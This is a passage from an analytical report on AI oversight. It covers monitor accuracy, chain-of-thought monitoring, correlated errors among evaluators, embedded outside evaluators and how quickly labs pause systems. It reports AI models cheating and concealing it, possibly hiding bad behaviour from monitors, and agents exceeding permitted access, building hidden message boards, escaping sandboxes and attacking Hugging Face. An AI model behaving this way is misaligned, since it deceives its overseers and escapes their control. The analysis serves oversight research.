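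Fewer warnings may mean that a model is behaving better or that it is hiding its bad behaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because this suggested that the company would also detect something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far less bad behaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. That advantage lasts only while the reasoning reveals what the model intends. The hit rate therefore depends on the model as well as the monitor, so a rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

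### Reports from outside researchers

Published error rates for outside reports are hard to find. To calculate one, someone would have to collect all the reports, including those that found nothing wrong, and decide which were right. In the Fable 5 case, the developer and the government agreed that Amazon's technique worked but disagreed about whether it was a serious problem. Researchers also have less reason to publish when they find nothing wrong, so outside checks probably find problems less often than published reports suggest.

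In 2025, Anthropic used an automated agent to produce thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. Anthropic was not acutely concerned about sabotage or loss of control, but it had some concern about misuse and flattery of users with every model except o3. It had no set of known correct answers to check these conclusions against. It took some comfort in the models having already been in public use for a while without major surprises, but that check is not available in the first days after a release.

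Confidentiality can distort the record further. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. If developers can hold back some reports, a low rate of published warnings does not mean outsiders found few problems.

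### A million sessions a day

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare enough. For example, a model might have a million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones would flag nine dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, the day's flags would take about 168 hours, or a full working day for 21 people.

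Developers deal with this by checking flags in stages, as OpenAI does with its four layers. The table assumes that each later check keeps 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of those in earlier checks. The results would be worse if the checks shared blind spots.

| Stage (illustration) | Dangerous sessions still flagged | Harmless sessions still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
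|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second check | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| After a third check | 7.3 | 0.1 | 99% |

The two extra checks remove almost all the false alarms, but they also raise the share of missed sessions from one in ten to nearly three in ten. Requiring more votes on a panel likewise reduces false alarms but increases misses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

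### Stopping a session and stopping a model

Interrupting flagged sessions can be justified even when 99 out of 100 flags are wrong. In the example, the monitor interrupts about 111 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. If letting a dangerous session continue does at least 111 times as much harm as interrupting a harmless one, it makes sense to stop every flagged session without waiting for a second check.

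Shutting down the whole model for a day would also prevent the one dangerous session that the monitor misses. But it would cut off the other 999,000 or so harmless sessions, so a shutdown is justified only if the missed session would be at least about a million times as harmful as a needless interruption. Someone who puts the ratio at 10,000 should stop every flagged session and leave the model running. This assumes that the monitor acts before the harm happens and that the danger comes from separate sessions.

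Judging the whole model requires evidence that the danger is more general, such as a rise in the number of flags. If dangerous sessions went from ten a day to 100, the monitor would produce about 1,090 flags instead of 1,009. If the monitor's errors are independent, the daily total typically varies by about 32 by chance, so the increase would be suggestive after one day and clear after four or five. In practice, the total also changes when users bring new kinds of task, which OpenAI mentions as a difficulty in comparing models.

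A single session can be enough to justify a pause or restriction if staff confirm what happened and the cause lies in the model. The monitor's false-alarm rate no longer matters once they have read the record and found that the model attacked an outside computer without being asked. They then have to find out how many other sessions could go the same way. OpenAI made this kind of decision when it paused its long-running model in response to incidents it had observed, not a count of unverified flags.

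### Why rare failures leave the hit rate uncertain

A monitor that catches every dangerous session in a small test may still miss some in use. If it misses 5 per cent of dangerous sessions on average, it has a 4.6 per cent chance of catching 60 out of 60 (0.95⁶⁰). No misses in 60 trials is therefore consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a miss rate of up to about 5 per cent. In general, after n trials without a miss, the upper limit m on the miss rate at the same confidence satisfies (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m is close to 3/n when n is above about 30.

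| Dangerous cases tested, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

OpenAI did not publish the size of its July test. If the test involved 20 serious actions and the monitor caught all of them, the true miss rate for such actions could still be as high as 14 per cent. That limit holds only if the test cases resemble future ones, and replays of past incidents overrepresent the kinds of failure somebody has already noticed.

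Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions avoids this bias, but it is slow. In the million-session example, the monitor misses one dangerous session a day, and a 5 per cent sample would include one of these about every 20 days. After 60 days, staff would have confirmed about 540 dangerous sessions among the flags and found about three in the sample. With only three, the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 25 per cent, even if staff recognised every dangerous session they saw.

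Warnings about whole models are even harder to check. If 1 per cent of reviews involved a serious problem, an evaluator would need about 6,000 reviews to encounter 60. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for rare failures by varying a model's tasks and surroundings. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or what share of rare failures the agents have found.

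### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Nobody can measure these rates precisely, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

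By the earlier formula, a pause is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem is at least 1 / (1 + R), where R is the harm of a missed problem divided by the harm of a needless pause. Any standard of proof therefore implies a value for R. Requiring 95 per cent certainty before pausing treats a needless pause as 19 times as harmful as a missed problem, while pausing whenever a problem is more likely than not treats the two as equally harmful. If a missed problem is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless pause, a chance of about 0.1 per cent is enough to justify pausing, and no test of a new model could establish danger or safety that precisely in a few days.

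The lower threshold also gives developers a better reason to test, because a company that must first rule out danger delays its own product if it tests poorly. If only proof of danger can stop a model, a company that runs few tests is unlikely to find that proof and can continue.

The Astra case supports acting early. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Had it waited for that conclusion, the less secure work could have continued for another 25 days. However, OpenAI both issued the warning and confirmed it, and it confirmed only that the model had an ability, not that it would do serious harm in use. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI still planned to release Astra, with the most advanced hacking features limited to a handful of partners.

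The objection to "cannot rule out" is that, taken literally, it applies to every model. No number of clean tests brings a risk to zero, and if a model can recognise tests, all of its results may be in doubt. A critic could keep a product off the market by naming a danger that nobody has examined, and the developer could never finish answering. OpenAI also reported that the precautions around Astra and the Hugging Face attack brought great cost and delays to its research, and a significant number of Astra tasks were still on hold on 18 August. But customers lost nothing they already had, as was also the case when OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If the same standard were applied to a system in use, customers would lose a working service because of a danger that was only possible.

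The standard becomes usable once it specifies how large a risk the developer must rule out and what evidence is enough. A developer might have to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its safeguards fail against fewer than one realistic attack in 100, which would take about 300 test attacks without a failure. The developer would then know in advance how to end a pause, and evaluators could argue about whether the attacks were realistic enough.

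## How independent several evaluators are

An evaluator's error rate, even if well measured, does not show whether other evaluators would make the same mistakes. The earlier tables for panels of five are based on the assumption that the members' errors are independent. But evaluators often run similar tests on material that one developer chose for them, so five evaluators may provide far fewer than five independent judgements.

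### What five similar judgements are worth

Suppose a company plants 100 known problems in test systems, and two laboratories each miss 20 of them. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same problem about four times (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If 12 problems escape both laboratories, they probably share a weakness. The error correlation, r, measures how far the overlap exceeds chance:

r = (share of problems that both miss − m²) / (m × (1 − m))

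Here m is each laboratory's miss rate, so r is (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the two laboratories' misses were independent and 1 if they always missed the same problems.

If n evaluators are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the average of their judgements is only as reliable as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

Effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

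Five evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent evaluators. Averaging their judgments reduces the mistakes that differ between them, but not the mistakes they all make.

| Error correlation | Five evaluators count as | Twenty evaluators count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
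| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A company whose five evaluators have a correlation of 0.5 with each other would gain more by reducing it to 0.3 than by hiring any number of similar evaluators.

The formula applies to averages, such as the mean of five estimates of the chance of a disaster. A k-of-n rule depends on whether at least k of the n evaluators approve, so its error rates need a separate calculation.

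### A blind spot that every evaluator shares

Suppose every evaluator's tests miss the same tenth of serious problems, perhaps because the harm appears only after weeks of use, and nobody votes to pause in those cases. No voting rule can then catch more than 90 per cent of serious problems. If each of the five evaluators still independently catches 80 per cent of the detectable problems, the hit rate of the two-of-five rule falls from 99.3 per cent to about 89 per cent (0.9 × 99.3).

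Letting a single objector stop the system would raise the hit rate by only about half a percentage point, while false alarms would rise from 8 to 41 per cent. An evaluator with different methods could help, but under a two-vote rule her vote changes nothing when only she can detect the problem. Her warning therefore has to trigger something by itself, such as a second examination in which the others use her methods.

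A blind spot also makes clean reports less reassuring. Five clean reports divide the odds of a serious problem by about 1,800 when errors are independent, but by only about six with the blind spot, because all five evaluators miss any problem in it. At a base rate of 1 per cent and with independent errors, pausing despite five clean reports makes sense only if a miss is at least about 183,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The blind spot lowers that threshold to about 580 times.

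### How often language models make the same mistakes

Li and Hai measured shared errors directly in their July 2026 experiment with 28 language models. Twenty were open-weight models from ten families, and the other eight came from eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The models judged whether evidence supported 400 factual claims and whether 400 worked mathematics solutions were correct. Half of the solutions contained one planted arithmetic error. The models also reviewed 357 short programs, 157 of which had a planted bug, and 400 answers that were either true or popular misconceptions. Each model voted "approve" or "reject" four times on every item, once with its randomness setting at zero and three times with a higher setting.

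To describe the overlap, Li and Hai treat each vote as the result of a hidden score:

Z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

W is a random influence shared by all the models, ε is a random influence on a single model, and a model approves an item if Z falls below the model's cut-off. The latent correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in Z that comes from W. Li and Hai estimate ρ separately for good and bad items, since models might fail together more often on one kind than on the other. In a decision about a pause, a bad item would correspond to a dangerous system, and an approval to a vote to keep the system in use.

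Repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, with a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Open-weight models from different families were less alike but still far from independent. Their correlations averaged about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, with individual pairs mostly between 0.24 and 0.85. After allowing for task and ability, there was no clear evidence that models from the same family shared more errors on bad items than other pairs did. Choosing evaluators from different families may therefore do little by itself to reduce shared errors.

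The next table applies the hidden-score model to the five evaluators used throughout, each with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The latent correlation is 0.6 in both states. With these error rates, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the votes themselves, so the five evaluators count as about two independent ones.

| Votes required (illustration) | Missed, independent errors | Missed, shared errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, shared errors |
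|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3.6% | 41% | 27% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 13% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 16% | 0.86% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 26% | 27% | 0.05% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 0.001% | 1.1% |

Shared errors make all five rules behave more like a single evaluator. The one-vote rule loses much of its protection against misses, and the five-vote rule loses much of its protection against false alarms. Adding members would help only a little. Under majority rule, the miss rate in this example cannot fall below about 14 per cent, however large the panel.

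The best k also changes. With a base rate of 1 per cent, it rises from three votes to five at a cost ratio of 10 and falls from two votes to one at a ratio of 1,000. Noisy evaluators caused the same shifts because their votes also carry less information. In Li and Hai's data, accounting for shared errors changed the threshold in about 41 per cent of cases.

They also show that unanimity can mislead when evaluators err together more on bad items than on good ones. In their theoretical example with nine voters, nine approvals are weaker evidence that an item is good than eight approvals and one rejection. On average, the measured tendency to err together was almost the same for good and bad items, so this problem is worth checking for, but there is little sign so far that it is common.

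### From language models to people and organisations

The reasoning applies to any panel whose members' errors overlap, but the measured correlations do not. The models gave one-word answers without discussing them, and Li and Hai switched off the commercial models' step-by-step reasoning. People can question each other and run another test, which may correct a mistake or spread it. They can also worry about their jobs or losing access to a company.

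The experiment also had between 157 and 200 bad items in each task. A panel is likely to see far fewer real emergencies, so it would have to use planted problems to estimate how often its members miss the same ones.

The figures are most directly relevant when evaluators delegate their work to AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to "heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents" and considered the agents' judgement much worse than that of human researchers. If three organisations used agents built on the same model, their analyses might be more like three outputs from one model than three separate opinions.

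### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices and systems but belongs to another organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to give such evaluators employee-like access, but neither had published detailed terms at the time. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a deeper arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

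OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Developer | Main subject | Some limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
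| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model evaluations and simulated attacks | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
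| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the voluntary White House accord it signed in September. The assessors' access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised earlier that month. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". According to Boise State Public Radio, no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. In December, researchers at the safety group Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*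 (2026).

No published terms give an embedded evaluator the power to stop a model. The most detailed are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. A warning could therefore reach a board with the authority to reverse a decision, but Transluce has no vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed their supervisor with stop authority to fill this gap.

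OpenAI's four assessors would also make a poor voting panel, because they mostly examine different things. If Apollo found signs that a model was working against its developers, Goodfire and Transluce might have no evidence either way. The four assessors' errors may be fairly independent, but each danger gets little more than one judgement. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

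### What evaluators have in common

The developer controls much of what evaluators see. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If no evaluator is allowed to read the decisive record, they will all miss it. Transluce plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused, which would at least warn readers that the evaluation may have missed something.

Evaluators may also use the same tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations. Common methods make results easier to compare and help newcomers avoid known mistakes, but a flaw in a recommended method would affect every evaluator who adopted it.

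A shared briefing can also make evaluators less independent. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, all of its non-public evidence came from Anthropic, through internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. If those sources gave a wrong explanation, a second evaluator who relied on the same documents and employees could easily accept it too.

Finally, evaluators may depend on the same funder. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds. This would remove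 the developer's direct financial influence over them, although several nonprofits could still depend on one donor.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose all financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and the industry. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and new payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Even where no money changes hands, a developer that picks five evaluators who already share its view of the risks will get five similar answers.

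### NASA's three kinds of independence

NASA sets a stricter standard for the reviewers who check its most critical software. They must be independent of the developers in three respects:

- **Technical independence:** people who did not build the software form their own understanding of the problem and use their own methods.
- **Managerial independence:** a separate organisation decides what to examine, and when, and reports its findings without the developers' permission.
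- **Financial independence:** the developers do not control the reviewers' budget, so they cannot cut it after an unwelcome report.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic fails the test of financial independence. Transluce is more financially independent because it takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It falls short on managerial independence because OpenAI approves its embedded staff and decides what they can see. METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably comes closest to NASA's standard, but Anthropic chose METR and set the limits on its access.

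NASA's standard concerns independence from the developer, but evaluators who meet it are not necessarily independent of each other. Five laboratories with separate budgets and managers could all run the same flawed test. A panel therefore needs a second check of whether its members miss the same problems.

### Better access or more separate judgements

Outside evaluators may not share a company's assumptions, but they miss much of the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider with ordinary product access cannot check these procedures.

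Evaluators who are given access can still disagree with their hosts. METR (2026) saw non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, and it concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It objected, for example, to the sample size and framing of a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. Without access, METR would have had less to disagree with. However, evaluators who see the same selected records and talk to the same approved employees can come to overlook more of the same things, and those who hope to be invited back share a reason to be gentle.

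The table compares these effects on a panel of five. The accurate evaluators have the usual error rates, and the less accurate ones catch 60 per cent of problems and raise false alarms 30 per cent of the time. The figures are the expected harm over 1,000 reviews under the best k, with a base rate of 1 per cent. One unit of harm is the harm done by one needless pause.

| Cost ratio (illustration) | Accurate, independent | Accurate, latent correlation of 0.6 | Accurate, shared 10% blind spot | Less accurate, independent |
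|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 55 | 24 | 95 |
| 100 | 66 | 214 | 161 | 479 |
| 1,000 | 148 | 624 | 990 | 926 |

If access improves judgement this much, it is usually worth having even when it makes evaluators' errors more alike. The exception is when evaluators share a blind spot and misses are extremely harmful. At a ratio of 1,000, the panel with the blind spot offers so little reassurance that the best rule is to pause without consulting it, and a panel of less accurate outsiders does slightly better.

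A mixed panel would avoid relying entirely on insiders or outsiders. Most members could work inside the company, while one or two outsiders tested the public product with their own methods and without the company's briefing. A lone warning from an outsider should prompt the insiders to look again, since it would otherwise have no effect under a two-vote rule. The company could check whether the outsiders add anything by planting problems and counting how many only the outsiders find.

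## The costs of delay and of needless pauses, and how staged responses change the rule

Each additional evaluator who must agree makes a needless pause less likely, but a dangerous system stays in use while the evaluators reach agreement. The earlier calculations ignored this delay and assumed that a pause would begin at once and prevent all the harm.

### How harm grows while people decide

The delay before a stop has four parts, one for each of the jobs involved:

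Harm before the stop = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to judge + hours to approve + hours to carry out)

If harm accumulates steadily, an hour saved on one job prevents as much harm as an hour saved on another. But some harms accelerate, for instance when AI agents pass a working attack on to other agents. If the total harm roughly doubles every half hour, stopping after three hours instead of one lets through about 21 times as much harm, compared with three times as much if harm were steady.

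The voting rule mostly affects the time to approve. Suppose all five evaluators would vote to pause, and each takes ten hours on average to reply, independently of the others. If their reply times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, the average wait for the kth vote out of n is

10 hours × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

| Votes required, out of five (illustration) | Average wait |
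|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours |
| 2 | 4.5 hours |
| 3 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | 12.8 hours |
| 5 | 22.8 hours |

Requiring three votes instead of one adds almost six hours, even though everyone agrees. Going from four votes to five adds ten hours, because the decision then has to wait for the slowest person.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show how long these jobs can take. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company missed what its agents were doing. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the internal software service that hosted the board. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests restarted. The leaders of that response did not know about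 the board, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Three days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting and the same day a separate security alert came in. A different voting rule would hardly have helped, because the people who could have called a vote did not know there was a reason to. Noticing a problem can take just as long. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal two months of agent activity on a public website.

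In August OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the teams on call should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule as covering training runs and evaluations. A pause under this rule doesn't require a vote, and whoever wants to continue has to produce the evidence that the alert is false.

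A training run tested these arrangements on 20 September. An agent that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network filter and began questioning an outside chatbot. The monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes, and a reviewer acknowledged it on Slack three minutes later, according to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. But the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to, and NDTV quotes OpenAI as admitting to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If this alert belonged to the most serious class, the stop came about two hours later than the company's rule allowed. The known harm was slight, since the agent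 learned only that the capital of France is Paris and sent 18 more questions.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Every job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks that number with Control Room before producing any output. Once someone stops a job, all its later requests fail, whichever model it tries to use. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the models. OpenAI says the last output comes at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop.

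Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that the 35 seconds start only when the instruction arrives, and OpenAI does not specify how long the instruction takes to arrive. The table compares the September run with what the newer rules would allow.

| Job | September run | With the 30-minute rule obeyed and Control Room in place |
|---|---|---|
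| Noticing | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Judging and approving | About 2.5 hours, including the stop by hand | Up to 30 minutes |
| Carrying out | Included above | Up to 35 seconds |
| Total | About 2 hours 50 minutes | About 46 minutes at most |

Most of the saving probably comes from deciding sooner. If staff had stayed confused for the same two and a half hours, a faster switch would have made little difference.

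Detecting problems faster also costs money every day, whether or not anything goes wrong. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent more computing, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass that cost on to customers.

### Stopping a product that people already use

All these times come from research systems. OpenAI says the infrastructure serving its customers is more centralised and already has tools for taking a model down (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). OpenAI has not published how long that takes.

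Ordinary faults give a rough idea of how quickly a developer can respond. In July 2025 a faulty code change disrupted one of OpenAI's models and ChatGPT's search feature. The disruption lasted no more than 55 minutes and ended when engineers rolled the change back (OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025)). Nobody had to judge whether the fault was dangerous, so a safety decision could easily take longer. Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5 about four and a half hours after the government's order, but that is little evidence of how long a developer would take to decide for itself.

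Restoring a service may take longer than stopping it. In December 2024, a new monitoring tool brought down the software that manages most of OpenAI's large computer clusters. The company identified the cause within minutes, but ChatGPT and its other services worked poorly or not at all for more than four hours, according to the times in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*.

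### What a needless pause costs

That outage also suggests how much service a pause would take away. At the time, OpenAI counted 300 million weekly ChatGPT users, a billion messages a day, and 1.3 million American developers building on its models. If messages were spread evenly through the day, about 180 million would normally have been sent during the outage. A full-day pause would have affected the full billion. These figures are about two years old.

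If users can switch to another system during a pause, they lose only the difference in usefulness between the paused system and the best substitute. That difference may be small for someone drafting letters and large for someone whose work depends on the strongest model.

Pausing an AI system can create work for the businesses that depend on it, and that work can outlast the pause. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an AI agent that pays a company's bills. Stopping the agent may not cancel payment instructions it has already sent to another system. Even if the alarm was false, staff then have to find out which payments are pending, which have gone through, and which they can still stop.

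A pause can also interrupt safety work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use internet tools, then examined the jobs one at a time. Safety and alignment research was among the work that had to move to more secure computers, although OpenAI gave it priority. In the week after Astra came under stricter security on 7 August, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models made up about 85 per cent of the drop, according to OpenAI's figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These figures measure only processor use, so they don't include what the delayed Astra research would have found.

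A pause may take tools away from defenders while attackers switch to other models. The June order on Fable 5 also left partners who used Claude Mythos 5 to repair software without it for two weeks, but it did not affect anyone attacking that software with a different model. A needless pause can therefore cause some of the same harm as a missed problem, so a cost ratio that counts only the income lost during a pause will be too high.

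### One vote to start a pause, three to keep it

A provisional pause separates the decision to stop a system quickly from the decision to keep it off. In this example, any one of the five original evaluators can pause the system for 24 hours. The system then resumes unless three of the five have voted to keep it off. The evaluators have their usual error rates and err independently.

| Outcome (illustration) | Serious problem present | Nothing wrong |
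|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.03% | 59% |
| Pause of one day | 5.8% | 40% |
| Pause that the panel confirms | 94% | 0.9% |

About 99.97 per cent of serious problems lead to at least a day's halt. A harmless system is halted in 41 per cent of reviews, but almost always for only a day. Using the three-vote rule alone would lead to the same confirmed pauses, but the system would stay in use while the evaluators worked.

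With a base rate of 1 per cent, the provisional pause prevents ten days of dangerous use per 1,000 reviews but also keeps the system off needlessly for about 405 days. The pause is therefore worthwhile if a day of dangerous use does at least 41 times as much harm as a day needlessly off (405 divided by 10).

This design works only if the evaluators finish within the day. If each has a 70 per cent chance of answering in time, as in the earlier example of absences, about 39 per cent of serious problems will not get the three votes needed. Staff can extend the deadline, but then every needless pause lasts longer.

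Shared errors weaken the second stage more than the first. With the latent correlation of 0.6 used earlier, 96 per cent of serious problems still lead to a one-day halt, but only 84 per cent lead to a long pause. Needless long pauses rise from 0.9 to 6.5 per cent of harmless reviews, because evaluators who share the first objector's mistake will confirm it.

### When short pauses become too common

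One-day pauses add up when reviews are frequent. If the panel reviews a harmless system every month, the two-stage rule turns it off for about five days a year. Weekly reviews would turn it off for about 21 days a year, and daily reviews would keep it off two days in every five, so a hospital could not depend on it.

Staff would also see about 41 needless pauses for every real one, so they would reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, and the people asked to confirm it might look less carefully. If their hit rate fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the share of serious problems that stay paused would fall from 94 to 68 per cent. Nearly a third of dangerous systems would then return to full use within a day of being paused, with a record suggesting that someone had checked them.

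Evaluators may also start to hold back, because it takes some courage to raise an objection that inconveniences hundreds of millions of people and that everyone expects to be wrong. Requiring two votes to start a pause would reduce the days of needless pause to about one a year with monthly reviews, while still catching 99.3 per cent of serious problems. But the pause would again have to wait for a second person, so a milder first step may be better.

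### Starting with a narrow restriction

Suppose the first objection blocks only the kind of request it concerns, and such requests make up 2 per cent of the system's use. If the harm from a needless block is proportional to the use it stops, five days of needless blocking a year do as much harm as about two and a half hours of full shutdown. The block is worthwhile if a day of dangerous use is at least 0.8 times as harmful as a needless day with the whole system off, compared with 41 times for a full pause. If the block prevents only half the harm from dangerous use, its threshold doubles to 1.6, which is still low.

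The company could then require more votes for each more severe action.

| Votes out of five (illustration) | Action | Share of serious problems reached | Needless uses per year, with monthly reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block the affected requests for a day | 99.97% | 4.9 |
| 2 | Pause the whole system for a day | 99.3% | 1.0 |
| 3 | Keep it off until it meets conditions for returning | 94% | 0.1 |

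A partial restriction works for a suspected recipe for a pathogen, because a developer can block questions about biology. It works less well when nobody knows which requests are dangerous, or when users have found a way around the filter. The average disruption also doesn't show who is affected, since all the blocked requests may come from the same few laboratories.

If the warning concerns agents acting on their own, the developer can restrict their tools instead. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in August guidance that emergency controls may need to cut agents' network access and their links to the computers running their models, according to Gulf News. Stopping an agent's own program may not be enough.

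### When it is worth waiting for another report

A fixed rule such as three out of five ignores the order in which reports arrive. In 1943 the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for wartime quality control that decides after each new result whether to stop testing. It uses the likelihood ratio, L, which starts at 1. As before, each warning multiplies L by 8 and each clean report by 2/9. If m is the highest acceptable miss rate and a the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, the test is approximately:

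- Pause when L ≥ (1 − m) / a.
- Clear the system when L ≤ m / (1 − a).
- Otherwise, get another report.

For a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the panel pauses the system if L reaches 95 and clears it if L falls to 0.051. Two clean reports in a row lower L to 0.049, which clears the system, and three warnings in a row raise it to 512, which pauses it. After two warnings and one clean report, L is 14, so the panel asks someone else.

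This procedure misses about 4.4 per cent of serious problems and raises false alarms in 0.4 per cent of reviews of harmless systems, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds than the three-out-of-five rule. It also needs fewer reports on average, just under three for a harmless system and about four for a dangerous one. But about one in 18 reviews of harmless systems, and one in seven reviews of dangerous ones, need six or more reports. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer results on average. Their proof assumes that results are independent and error rates are known, which may not hold for AI evaluators.

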